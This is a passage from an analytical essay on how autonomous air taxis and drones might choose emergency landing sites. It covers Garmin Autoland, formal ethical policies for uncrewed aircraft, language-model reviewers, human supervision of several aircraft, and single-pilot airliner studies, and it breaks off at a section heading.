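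This would prevent many dilemmas, but the operator would need more landing pads and longer routes, and may have to leave some districts without a service. The plan also depends on its assumptions about what can fail. If the fault leaves 15 seconds of power instead of 60, every pad may be out of reach, and the computer must go to the next place on its list. Somebody decided whether parks come before rivers on that list. That decision ranks the safety of the passengers against that of the people in the park, even though whoever made it may have thought they were only choosing landing sites. Planning in advance reduces the number of such choices and means that the rest are made earlier.

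How often an aircraft would get that far down its list is a separate, empirical question. Van Dijk offers no figures, though he and Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's head of autonomy, both believe that cars have the harder problem. Lovegren says that a car may encounter a child who runs into the road after a football, whereas in the air "you're operating with professionals, largely". That is true in normal flight, but an aircraft making an emergency landing away from an airport can come down among the public, including children.

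Lovegren argues mainly for predictability. Wisk bases its system on fixed rules, much like an airliner's autopilot, and uses the FAA's training standards for pilots to check that the system covers everything a pilot does. The aircraft will make some decisions on its own, but "it's not like it's making decisions and nobody knows what it's going to do".

The case for having aircraft follow fixed rules is moral as well as technical. Other pilots and controllers can learn what a rule-based aircraft will do and keep out of its way. Engineers can test its response to the same emergency a thousand times before anyone boards, and after an accident investigators can trace which rule applied. Pilots who improvise sometimes do brilliantly, as in the Hudson River landing, but they sometimes choose a river when a field behind it would have been better. A rule that performed slightly worse than the best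 pilot but much better than the average one would save lives.

But a predictable rule can still be a bad one. If every air taxi of a certain model heads for the nearest open ground even when people are there, the rule's predictability does not make those people any safer. The two engineers also differ over how the machine should work. Van Dijk's company uses statistical techniques to deal with uncertainty, which makes it harder to predict what the system will do, and regulators are still working out how to certify such techniques. Lovegren relies on Wisk's supervisors on the ground. But the aircraft would make "immediate decisions in the name of safety", such as how to respond to a failure, so it would act alone when a supervisor has no time to intervene.

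### Garmin Autoland

The best evidence for this view is that regulators have already used ordinary airworthiness certification to approve a machine that selects where to land in an emergency. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, introduced Autoland in 2019 to land small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. The FAA approved it for three models the following year. By early 2026, according to King Air Magazine, it was certified for eight models and installed in more than 1,700 aircraft.

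Autoland starts when someone on board presses a button, when the pilot has not touched anything for a certain time, or when the cabin loses pressure. It then analyses the weather, the aircraft's condition and its navigation data, selects an airport and calculates a route. Ryan (2026) explains in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* that the system allows for terrain and remaining fuel on the way. A synthetic voice announces the emergency on the international distress frequency and the airport's own. Close to the runway, the system lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

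The system considers only airports as landing places. Published descriptions of it mention no fields, roads or rivers, and no count of the people living under the approach. They also do not explain how it weighs a nearby airport in poor weather against a distant one in good weather. The system can serve its purpose without considering other landing sites or counting the people below, because an aircraft with a sound engine and an unconscious pilot can usually fly on to a runway, and people already keep runways clear.

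Garmin's Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest account, based largely on a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Two pilots had left Aspen, Colorado, in a twin-engine King Air without passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. They put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed safely. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported that the FAA confirmed the activation and said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

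Both pilots were conscious throughout. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland either flies the whole landing or returns full control to the pilots, so they decided to leave it on, watch it and take over if it malfunctioned. The operator justified this by the pilots' emergency authority under American law. The landing is good evidence that the system works in difficult conditions outside a test programme. It is weaker evidence for flight without a pilot, because two qualified people were watching and could have overruled the system's choice of airport at any point.

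The synthetic voice also announced on the frequency that the pilot was incapacitated, which was false. Garmin had designed the message for the emergency it expected, but the system broadcast it during a different one. No harm came of it. The controller, who believed that the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and helped keep the runway empty by telling another pilot that the airport was closed.

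Regulators have since approved Autoland for more aircraft. In September 2026 the Swiss manufacturer Pilatus announced that the FAA and EASA had certified the system for its PC-12 PRO, after test flights that covered everything from activation to engine shutdown. At the end of the month, the FAA approved it for another single-engine turboprop, the Epic E1000 AX, in which passengers can reach activation buttons in several parts of the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

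So regulators will trust software to choose a landing place, at least when every option is a runway. The air taxi over the city has a minute of power and may have no runway within reach. To cover that case, a designer would have to add parks, roads and water to Autoland's list of landing places. The software would also need some way to compare the risk to people in those places with the risk to people on board, which certification of the present system did not have to address.

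### Who bears the risk

A safety target limits total harm but does not determine who suffers it. A delivery company that flies 10,000 hours a year over a town of 50,000 people and exactly meets the JARUS target of one death per million hours would kill one person every hundred years on average. If the company spreads its routes evenly, each resident's chance of being killed in a given year is one in five million. If it sends every drone over one estate of 500 people beside its depot, their chance is one in 50,000 and everyone else's is zero. Both arrangements meet the target, and both fall into the same ground risk class provided the estate is no more densely populated than the rest of the town.

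Defenders of the view can reply that crewed aviation has always distributed risk unevenly. People who live under the approach to a busy airport face more risk than people across town, and an airliner can be certified whether or not that risk is shared fairly. Governments deal with the distribution of risk through planning law, flight paths and compensation. Defenders can therefore argue that delivery drones should not have to meet a standard of fairness that airliners do not.

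The reply has some force, but JARUS did not simply copy the practice of crewed aviation. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the engineering consultancy Egis, describes how drone operators used to average the population along a route. JARUS's technical annex explains that averaging suits crewed aircraft, where the passengers bear the highest risk and are exposed for the entire flight. A person on the ground is exposed only while the aircraft is near. For this reason, the current method scores a drone's route by its densest stretch, so it already takes some account of who is in danger as well as how much danger there is.

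The accident rates behind today's targets come from decades of flights with a pilot on board. When an engine failed, the pilot looked for a place to land and usually tried to avoid people. An uncrewed fleet might match those rates by having fewer failures, even if it handled the remaining failures by a rule that few pilots would accept.

A regulator who holds this view could meet part of the objection by limiting the yearly risk to any one person. A limit of one in a million would require the company to move most of its flights away from the estate. Such a limit protects people from repeated exposure, but it would do little to settle whether the air taxi with a minute of power left should be set to prefer the park or the river, because a single flight adds almost nothing to anyone's yearly risk either way.

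## The view that the aircraft needs an explicit ethical policy

The air taxi's choice between the park and the river will depend on some ranking of harms. Some researchers conclude that the people responsible should write the ranking down, let others examine it and build the aircraft to use it in flight.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that the law assumes a pilot will not use the aircraft to commit murder, and will break the rules of the air if a life depends on it. We have to assume this because nobody can inspect a pilot's future behaviour. Engineers can inspect software, so they can require it never to do anything dangerous unless it has no other option, and then check whether it complies. If the policies were written down, a regulator could also compare companies' priorities before approving any flights.

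### Dubot's eight rules

Dubot attempted such an ordering in 2012. He looked for the values behind the rules of the air and added ICAO's eleven expectations of air traffic management, which include safety, fair access and capacity. For the form he turned to robot ethics, especially Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which each law gives way to the ones above it. In brief, his rules require an autonomous aircraft to do the following:

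1. Avoid injuring anyone, and use the controls meant to prevent injury if someone is in danger.
2. Stay in contact with authorised people and obey them, unless this conflicts with rule 1.
3. Protect itself and other human property, unless this conflicts with rules 1 or 2.
4. Behave predictably, unless every planned option conflicts with rules 1 to 3.
5. Follow the rules on right of way, emergencies and interception, unless this conflicts with rules 1 to 3.
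6. Know its own identity and status, and report them honestly.
7. Avoid significantly reducing the performance of the air traffic system, unless rules 1 to 3 require it.
8. Keep a complete record of its actions.

Dubot tested the rules' order of priority on a difficult case. A crewed aircraft is closing fast on an uncrewed one, which can avoid a collision only by turning across the path of a second uncrewed aircraft that has right of way. Rule 5 forbids the turn, and rule 3 counts against it because the two uncrewed aircraft might collide. But staying on course endangers the people in the crewed aircraft, so rule 1 takes priority and the first uncrewed aircraft turns. Most people would accept that decision. Dubot worried that pilots might exploit it by cutting in front of uncrewed aircraft that they knew would give way, and he relied on the records kept under rule 8 to expose such pilots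 afterwards.

The order does not resolve every conflict. Rules 4 and 5 both rank below rules 1 to 3, but neither ranks above the other, so there is no instruction for an aircraft that can give way only by an unpredictable manoeuvre. Rule 1 protects the air taxi's passengers and the people in the park equally, so it does not determine how to choose between them.

Dubot also proposed a simpler set of three rules that, unlike his other set, puts obedience to authorised people above the safety of people and property. He did so partly because he expected the public to accept autonomous flight more readily if a human order could override everything else. Under these rules, a controller who mistakenly told the aircraft to hold its course would keep it flying towards the crewed one. Dubot wrote both sets in ordinary language and planned to translate them into formal logic later.

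### An agent that compares plans

Four computer scientists went further and built working software, called Ethan, which they describe in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). Ordinary control routines steer the aircraft, while a program called a rational agent makes the high-level decisions. The agent has beliefs, such as that the brakes have failed, and goals, such as taking off. A programmer supplies a library of plans, each of which specifies the event that triggers it, the beliefs the agent must have before using it, and the steps to carry out.

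On a normal flight, the agent does no ethical reasoning. Engineers have already checked its library of plans against the rules of the air, and the design assumes that following those plans is ethical. The agent uses its ethical policy only when no plan fits the situation or when the plan it has tried isn't working. It then requests new routes from a separate planning program, which labels each route with the principles it risks violating. These labels depend on the phase of flight, because a move ten metres to the left may hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The agent uses the labels to select the route that violates its policy least, then passes that route to the control routines. If the route fails, the agent tries the next best.

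A simple veto on unethical plans would be useless when landing anywhere could hurt someone, so the agent may violate its principles, but only if it has no better option. In their earlier paper, Dennis and colleagues wrote the routes and labels for each test by hand, so the tests did not show whether a real planner could label routes correctly.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the formal definitions. An ethical principle is written Eφ, where φ is a statement such as "no person comes to harm", and the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a pair, Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is an order that compares every two of them and allows ties. Eφ₁ > Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is *less* grave, the opposite of what most readers would expect. Every policy also contains an empty principle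 that nothing can violate, which ensures that doing no wrong always ranks above doing some.

For an uncrewed aircraft, they propose ranking harm to people as the gravest, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft, and damage to property. We can number these ranks from 4 for people down to 1 for property.

To compare two plans, the agent counts how many principles of the gravest rank each plan violates. The plan with fewer violations is more ethical. If the counts are equal, the agent compares the plans at the next rank down, and so on. Plans that tie at every rank are equally ethical. One additional violation at a graver rank therefore outweighs any number of violations at lower ranks, so a plan that wrecks the aircraft and a barn is better than one that harms a sheep.

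The policy can also rank violations of the rules of the air, which gives the agent something like a pilot's power to depart from them. In one test, another aircraft approaches head-on. The uncrewed aircraft turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three routes. Turning left breaks a rule of the air, at rank 2. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft, at the more serious rank 4. An emergency landing risks the same collision, as well as hitting objects on the ground and breaching the minimum height. The agent turns left. When the intruder matches the turn, the agent returns to base, because landing carries the same risk of hitting an aircraft and adds other violations.

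### The emergency landing

In the main landing test, the aircraft has four possible landing sites. Dennis and colleagues had earlier tried a version with more detailed principles, in which the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe site. The table shows which principles each landing would violate, with ranks in brackets.

| Landing place | General policy | Detailed low-fuel version |
|---|---|---|
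| Empty field | Nothing | Not available |
| Empty public road | Property (1) | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Property (1) | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (4) | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

Under the general policy, the empty field is the best place to land because landing there violates none of its principles. The field with people is the worst. The road and the power-line field each violate only the principle on property, so if the aircraft can't reach the empty field, the policy gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

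The detailed version breaks the tie. Landing on the road or among the power lines could damage critical infrastructure, so each has one violation at rank 4. At rank 3, the power-line field has another violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road.

Dennis and colleagues used model checking, an automatic search through every possible behaviour of a model, to prove that the agent follows its policy. If the agent still chooses a bad landing place, the fault must lie in its beliefs, the planner's labels or the policy.

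### Whose property comes first

The general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property. Suppose a delivery drone is failing above a farm. It can come down on a polytunnel, which would cushion its fall but ruin a grower's seedlings, or in an irrigation pond, which would destroy the drone but harm nothing else. Under the policy, it comes down on the polytunnel, so a stranger bears the loss and the operator keeps its drone. Dubot put the aircraft and other property in the same rule, and considered having cheap uncrewed aircraft crash deliberately to avert a danger. Putting the aircraft first makes more sense if it has passengers, since a landing that wrecks it may also kill them, but the principle on people already covers that case.

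Dennis and colleagues offered the list as an example of their method, and their own tests do not follow its order. In the low-fuel version, damage to the aircraft ranks lowest, below damage to infrastructure and objects on the ground. It also ranks lowest in a test where the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. The aircraft can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of the airport staff, or continue towards a crewed aircraft that is crossing the runway. Hitting the crewed aircraft ranks as the gravest outcome, and the agent turns left.

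The computer code printed with the brake test assigns numbers to the same concerns in reverse order, from 4 for damage to the aircraft itself down to 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft. An agent that used those numbers and treated 4 as the gravest would fly straight into the crewed aircraft. Given the reported result, the reversal is probably a mistake in the listing. But it is a good argument for writing priorities down, since anyone who reads the paper can find the mistake. If the same reversal were hidden in a route planner's settings, it might go unnoticed until an accident.

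### No headcount and no odds

The agent counts the principles a plan violates, not the people it might hurt. If the air taxi had the general policy, both landing sites would violate the principle on people, because landing in the park could injure those on the grass and landing in the river might drown the passengers. The two plans would tie at the most serious rank. The river would also ruin the aircraft, whereas firm ground might leave it intact, so the agent would choose the park. It would endanger a few dozen people instead of two to avoid damaging the aircraft, which no sensible designer would want.

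A designer could prevent this by splitting the principle on people into one part for passengers and one for people on the ground, but would then have to decide which part is more serious, a question the law leaves open. The brake test already includes a decision of this kind. It ranks hitting a crewed aircraft as worse than hitting a person, presumably because an aircraft may hold several people. But this also makes hitting a two-seater with only a pilot aboard worse than hitting a group of ground staff.

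The results also depend on how finely the designer divides the principles. The road and the power-line field tie only because the general policy groups infrastructure and objects on the ground together as property.

The labels contain no probabilities either. Dennis and colleagues say that they consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not to what degree. An engineer must still choose how likely an injury has to be before the planner adds the label for people. Suppose the aircraft can land on a road or in a field. On the road, it would damage property and have a 1 in 1,100 chance of hitting someone. In the field, it would damage nothing but have a 1 in 900 chance of hitting a lone walker. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, only the field gets the label for people, so the aircraft lands on the road. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, both places get that label, and the road also has the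 label for property, so the aircraft lands in the field. The choice of threshold changes where the aircraft lands even though the ranking stays the same.

A strict ranking can also hide indirect harm. Cutting a power line counts as damage to property, the least serious violation, even if the line supplies a hospital. The agent could treat the landing as a danger to people only if the planner traced its consequences as far as the patients.

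### Reasons for a simple ranking, and possible repairs

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, acknowledge that their ethical features may need information about severity and uncertainty. They did not combine all harms into one score because human well-being is hard to express as a function, and because mathematical methods that balance several objectives at once make the system's choices harder for people to understand and for engineers to verify. They concede that, without an agreed moral theory, the best such a system can achieve is "choosing the right outcome most of the time".

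These are good reasons when the aircraft has to pass certification. A resident, a lawyer and an engineer can all read a list of four principles and object to the order, but few residents could do the same with a page of weights. A ranking also gives an answer quickly in an emergency, and investigators can reconstruct that answer afterwards.

As a repair, Dennis and Fisher propose separating the evidence from the decision. Several modules would each assess one kind of ethical concern, such as safety or privacy, and could report how certain and how severe a harm is, and whom and how many people it affects. Another program, the arbiter, would use these reports to compare the options. For the air taxi, a safety module could report a few dozen people in the park and two in the river, with the odds of injury for each. The arbiter would still need a rule for weighing a small chance of many injuries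 against a large chance of two deaths. Dennis and Fisher say that the structure alone solves none of the challenges they list. Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, still list how to reason about risk and uncertainty as a question for future work.

The 2018 survey also describes a system, GenEth, that weighs degrees of harm. Ethicists judge sample cases, and the software learns from them how large a gain on one duty justifies a loss on another. A big gain in privacy, for example, might outweigh a slight loss of safety. This makes the policy less all-or-nothing than a strict ranking, but harder to read. A fairly simple case study with a care robot needed 13 regions, each with its own preference.

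The ranked policy also handles overlapping situations poorly. Each phase of flight has its own list of principles, and Dennis and colleagues assumed that an aircraft is always in exactly one phase that its designers foresaw. If an intruder appears during an emergency landing, the agent may have to compare a principle from the landing list with one from the collision list, although nobody has ranked them against each other.

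### Grades and other moral theories

In his master's thesis, *Design of Ethical Autonomous Agents for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Fuzzy Logic*, Smith (2022) used a different method, fuzzy logic, to choose an emergency landing. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. A field with three people might count as "crowded" to degree 0.2 and a full stadium to degree 1, so the result can change gradually rather than abruptly. Smith's rules followed utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. He connected the agent to the flight simulator X-Plane and gave it several landing options with different ethical implications. The system displayed a graph to explain its choice.

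The simulation was a reasonable test of whether the aircraft would carry out the choice its rules produced, but it covered only one emergency and could not show that the rules gave people, animals and property the right weight. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) addresses the complaint that graded judgements are hard to verify by representing the decisions as Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and transitions with a precise mathematical meaning.

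Counting consequences can favour crashing a drone into a crowded stadium. In an example from *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023), a drone is seconds from losing power above a football match. It can fall into the stadium, or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. Both options violate a principle on harming people, so the general ranked policy would rank them equally. A utilitarian might well choose the stadium, despite the thousands of people in it, because a small drone would probably hit one or two of them, while a collision could kill everyone on the aircraft.

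A more sophisticated moral theory can also fail in ways its designers do not expect. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home meant to evacuate its occupants if a fire broke out after dark. It used the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given turning on the lights a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and the occupants' safety a value of +10. The occupants needed light to see their way out, so the system treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. The researchers who built the model had thought it straightforward, and they could not at first agree on how to fix it. An air taxi using the same principle might rule out dumping fuel or breaking a fence to save its passengers.

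Recent proposals vary in how much they rely on a fixed order of priorities. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint about drones that scare birds away from runways, combines several moral theories with legal factors and the interests of animals, including the birds. Its unsolved problems include how to define the scores and what to do when the theories disagree. *Formal Raising* (2026) keeps an explicit order but makes it configurable, and adds explanations of how the system resolves conflicts.

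### Language models as reviewers

All these designs require someone to list the relevant considerations in advance, but language models can comment on situations that nobody anticipated. In *Runtime Advocates*, Hernandez and Cleland-Huang (2025) had a language model advise the human operator of emergency-response drones in three roles. The Safety Controller relies on engineering standards, the Regulatory Auditor on documents such as the FAA's drone rules, and the Ethical Governor on European data protection law, a transparency standard and Red Cross codes of conduct.

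One of their tests involved a forced landing on a neighbour's lawn with five minutes of battery left. The Ethical Governor advised the operator to avoid recording private property and to look out for people who needed help. It did not mention that the drone might hit someone on the lawn. The Safety Controller recommended finding a valid landing zone quickly to avoid "property conflicts", and the Regulatory Auditor called for strict separation from the restricted property. Each piece of advice is reasonable on its own, but none of it ranks the possible harms. The Ethical Governor's answer also reflects its source documents, which are mostly about data and humanitarian work. Whoever selects those documents sets an ethical policy, though one less visible than Dubot's list.

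*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for search drones that includes the same three reviewers. When a drone's camera finds a possible clue, a language model assesses its relevance and generates a plan for the reviewers to check. If the plan is to cross protected airspace to look for survivors from a capsized boat, the regulatory reviewer might flag the violation, while the ethical reviewer might rate it as justified because lives are at stake. If the disagreement isn't resolved, the system refers the plan and the reviewers' concerns to the human operator. Separate software enforces hard limits on height, distance, battery reserve and forbidden areas, whatever the language model recommends.

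This suits an unforeseen search better than a fixed list would, but the model's judgement was inconsistent. In a search for a cyclist on a red bicycle, it classed a damaged blue bicycle once as relevant and once as irrelevant. Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the full system only in simulation, with seven descriptions of missing people, 20 clues and three locations.

The reviews were also slow. Each step that used the language model, GPT-4o, took 30 to 45 seconds, and the system needed five such steps to assess a clue, plan a response, review it and decide whether to involve a person. The total was between two and a half and nearly four minutes, about as long as the Hudson flight stayed in the air after it hit the birds. Newer models would probably be faster and more consistent. A search drone can often wait for the operator to settle a dispute, but the air taxi has a minute of power and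 can't reach an operator if its link is down.

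## The view that a person must keep the authority to decide

Some philosophers, engineers and pilots hold that a machine should not decide whom to endanger, however fast, consistent or good its choices are, or should do so only where someone has expressly given it that authority. For them, a better ranking of harms would not settle who is entitled to make the air taxi's choice between the park and the river.

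### What software cannot care about

The philosopher Linda Eggert makes a careful version of this argument about self-driving cars and weapons, and much of it applies to any system whose software decides whether to harm someone, and whom. It rests on what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, which means noticing that something matters morally, weighing it against other considerations in an unfamiliar situation, and caring about getting the answer right. Eggert argues that even if software followed a rulebook and made the same choices as a conscientious person, it would not be complying with a duty, because that involves knowing what morality requires and which alternatives one is turning down.

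Eggert suggests that it may be wrong in itself to hand moral decisions to something that cannot want to do the right thing. Most people would object to appointing a psychopath as a criminal judge, even if the psychopath's sentences were much like those of other judges. Other reasons can outweigh this one, and some tasks, such as sorting recycling, need no moral understanding. Eggert thinks it probably matters most in decisions that involve a moral sacrifice, such as harming innocent people to prevent something worse, and the air taxi's choice is close to that.

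Safety is the obvious reason against this view. Suppose automatic emergency landings killed half as many people as landings under human control. Eggert considers a similar trade-off, between reducing harm and being able to hold someone accountable for it, and finds it troubling to prefer more harm merely to keep someone accountable. It would be hard to treat moral receptiveness differently and insist on human decisions if more people died as a result.

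Eggert also gives a reason not to copy pilots' choices into software. People are usually allowed to put their own lives ahead of strangers', but a state has to value all its citizens' lives equally, so a regulator may be unable to approve as a rule what an individual is allowed to do. We might forgive a pilot aboard the air taxi who avoided the river for fear of drowning, but the software has no life to protect. A designer who gave it the same preference would need a different justification, such as a special duty to passengers.

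The argument is less convincing against a short written policy than against software that learns its behaviour from data. If an aircraft spares people before property because a person wrote that rule, someone with a full moral sense has already thought about the decision. It is also unclear how receptive a pilot can be in an emergency. The Hudson captain, for example, had no time to work out the risk to people in Manhattan.

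In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, aerospace engineers Hobbs and Li (2023) argue that designing an ethical AI may be practically impossible, but that people can design and use AI ethically. They worry that crediting software with ethical behaviour leads people to expect too much of it. They define ethics as the rules that societies make for the just use of technology, and point out that societies differ. In surveys, for example, different groups gave different answers about what a self-driving car should do in a crash.

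This is partly a dispute about words. If an aircraft running Dennis and colleagues' policy lands on an empty road instead of in a field with people, Hobbs and Li would credit its designers and operators, but the aircraft would behave the same way. Hobbs and Li's wording is useful in practice because it directs attention to the people who approve the software and decide where it may fly, though those people still need to know which ranking to approve.

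### Permission as well as ability

Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, proposes a way to settle what the software may decide, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026). Yi imagines an air taxi over a dense city when a thunderstorm blocks its planned route. Its communications have deteriorated, and another aircraft is entering the same corridor. The software may well be able to choose a new route, but Yi distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the right to make it, and sets five conditions:

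1. Authority: the law and the operator's rules permit the system to make this particular decision.
2. Assurance: there is evidence that it performs well within a defined set of circumstances.
3. Auditability: investigators can later reconstruct the decision, the information behind it and any handover of control.
4. Adaptability: someone checks whether the permission still holds when the weather, the data or the software changes.
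5. Answerability: a person or organisation can explain what the system did, correct it and respond to any harm.

Yi proposes these five conditions, and no regulator has adopted them as a set. They would improve on current practice for the air taxi. The operator would have to get explicit permission for it to land outside a designated pad, and the aircraft would have to record that it had assessed both the park and the river and why it selected one. But an operator could meet all five conditions with a policy that always put passengers ahead of people on the ground, as long as a regulator had authorised it. The conditions mostly concern who may decide and on what evidence, and they leave open what the right decision is.

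Yi would have regulators and operators sort decisions into levels, because requiring a person to approve everything would defeat the purpose of automation and could itself be dangerous. The aircraft could make some decisions automatically, such as small changes of speed to keep its distance from other traffic. It would need a person's confirmation for others, perhaps including a diversion to another city because a passenger feels ill. In an emergency it could act without asking, and people would review the decision afterwards.

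Engineers often describe the person's role in similar terms. According to Hobbs and Li, a human is "in the loop" if the system does nothing without their approval, which suits decisions with plenty of time between them. A human "on the loop" supervises and can guide the system while it acts by itself. With the human "out of the loop", the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions.

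At the level that requires confirmation, the aircraft may request permission to divert and get no reply. It still has to do something, so someone must choose a default and decide how long the aircraft should wait. A review after an emergency can improve the rule for later flights, but it comes too late for the people in the park. Keeping a person in charge of a decision therefore depends on whether that person can make it in time. Yi recognises the danger that the person formally responsible may lack the time, information or practical means to change what happens.

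### One supervisor, three air taxis

In July 2026 Wisk announced that it and NASA had simulated one person on the ground supervising three air taxis at once. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the exercise linked Wisk's laboratory in California to NASA's nearby airport simulator. The aircraft followed fixed instrument routes among conventional traffic, and the supervisors talked directly to air traffic controllers, who used their existing procedures. Researchers measured how quickly the supervisors responded to messages, how long tasks were delayed, how well they understood the situation and how heavy they found the workload.

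The journalist Paul Brinkmann reported that the simulations ran for four days, with supervisors from Wisk and controllers provided by NASA. Some flights included emergencies, such as an abandoned approach followed by a landing elsewhere, and sometimes one supervisor had more than one at a time. Wisk said afterwards that a single supervisor could safely manage three aircraft.

That may be true, but outsiders have little to check it against. None of the press accounts gives scores for any of the measures or the number of supervisors who took part, and Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. In AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026), a Wisk manager calls proof that one supervisor can handle several flights "paramount" to making air taxis affordable. The emergency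 Wisk described also had a fairly good solution, because the aircraft could land somewhere else.

Earlier research suggests that three is near the upper limit for this kind of work. In January 2026 researchers from NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology reported that operators could focus on only one problem at a time and wanted automation to handle the routine work. They thought going from four aircraft to ten would change the task fundamentally. One of them, Michael Politowicz, told the magazine Aerospace America that the right number depends on what the operator has to do. The delivery company Zipline, for instance, has had one person oversee 24 drones.

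In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) reanalysed a NASA simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each managed four or twelve air taxis and made the radio calls for all of them. With twelve aircraft, the pilots' ratings of their workload almost reached the top of the scale. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common even with four. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots supervised four drones successfully in complex situations, but did worse when two other aircraft entered the airspace at once from different directions.

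These results are good evidence that one person can supervise three or four highly automated aircraft while little goes wrong. None of the studies set out to test whether that person could also make a hard moral choice about one of the aircraft at short notice, so the results are much weaker evidence of that.

### When people step in

A supervisor also has to judge when to override the software. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied how test crews made this judgment in a small two-seater that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself, with a safety pilot either on board or at a ground control station. The aircraft collected about 200 hours of test data between 2021 and 2023. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data, and estimated from 0 to 1 how much they had trusted the system at each moment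 and how much trust they had needed to leave it alone. They took over when the trust they needed exceeded the trust they had.

The crews needed the most trust during landing. On take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software. In cruise, the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot, and trust slowly grew. Some pilots took over on the ground only because the software taxied too slowly for their liking. In tests that shook the aircraft, pilots accepted rougher motion when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew it had finer control.

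Five participants rated their own trust long after the flights, all of which were normal, so the study cannot show how people behave in an emergency. Most of the researchers also worked for Ribbit, the company that developed the system. But the pattern is plausible, and it raises a concern about remote supervision. If trust is highest in cruise, a battery failure during cruise would come when the supervisor is least ready to take over. A supervisor in an office also cannot feel the vibrations and sudden movements that made the test pilots wary.

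Attention is also a difficulty when a person supervises several aircraft. *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision* (2024), a set of slides by NASA's Chancey and Politowicz, summarises earlier experiments on this. In one, students watched up to three videos of vehicles, and another task interrupted half of the students. The interrupted students perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Experts may cope better, because they recognise familiar patterns. Still, a supervisor who turns from one air taxi to another may know where the second one is without realising that it is in trouble.

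### Taking one pilot off the flight deck

Pilots' associations focus mainly on airliners. IFALPA, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, told ICAO's Assembly that automation can make flying with two pilots safer but "cannot compensate for the only one remaining pilot in the flight deck". It listed workload, fatigue, security and sudden illness among the dangers of flying with one pilot. Pilots have jobs to protect, which is a reason to examine their evidence as well as their conclusion.

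That evidence comes largely from a study EASA commissioned. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined a plan to let one pilot fly a large airliner during cruise while the other sleeps. They used interviews, a large survey and experiments in two airliner simulators, where the resting pilot was away for up to two and a half hours. They concluded that safety equivalent to that of a normal crew "can currently not be demonstrated".

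Researchers found no adequate substitute for several things a second pilot does. A second pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and can pick up signs that sensors may miss, such as sweating or a change in skin colour. The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion after a passenger fell ill, and the crew corrected the error only after the resting pilot returned. Crews reported that it was hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, although they handled an engine fire no worse than usual.

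This conclusion did not prove that the plan is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could judge how well those systems would work. The conclusion is also the researchers' own and does not bind EASA. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency nevertheless put the idea on hold until more research and new technology are available. In a statement carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots accepted that this was "not a final verdict" but called it a reminder that "safety cannot be compromised for commercial convenience".

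For uncrewed aircraft, the study supports both sides. It shows how much people contribute by checking each other, and an air taxi with one remote supervisor would have less of that checking than an airliner. But the pilot who chose the wrong airport was a trained human with full authority and a few minutes to think, so keeping a person in charge does not ensure good decisions. A remote supervisor with three aircraft might need a second person to check their decisions.

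### How much of the minute is left

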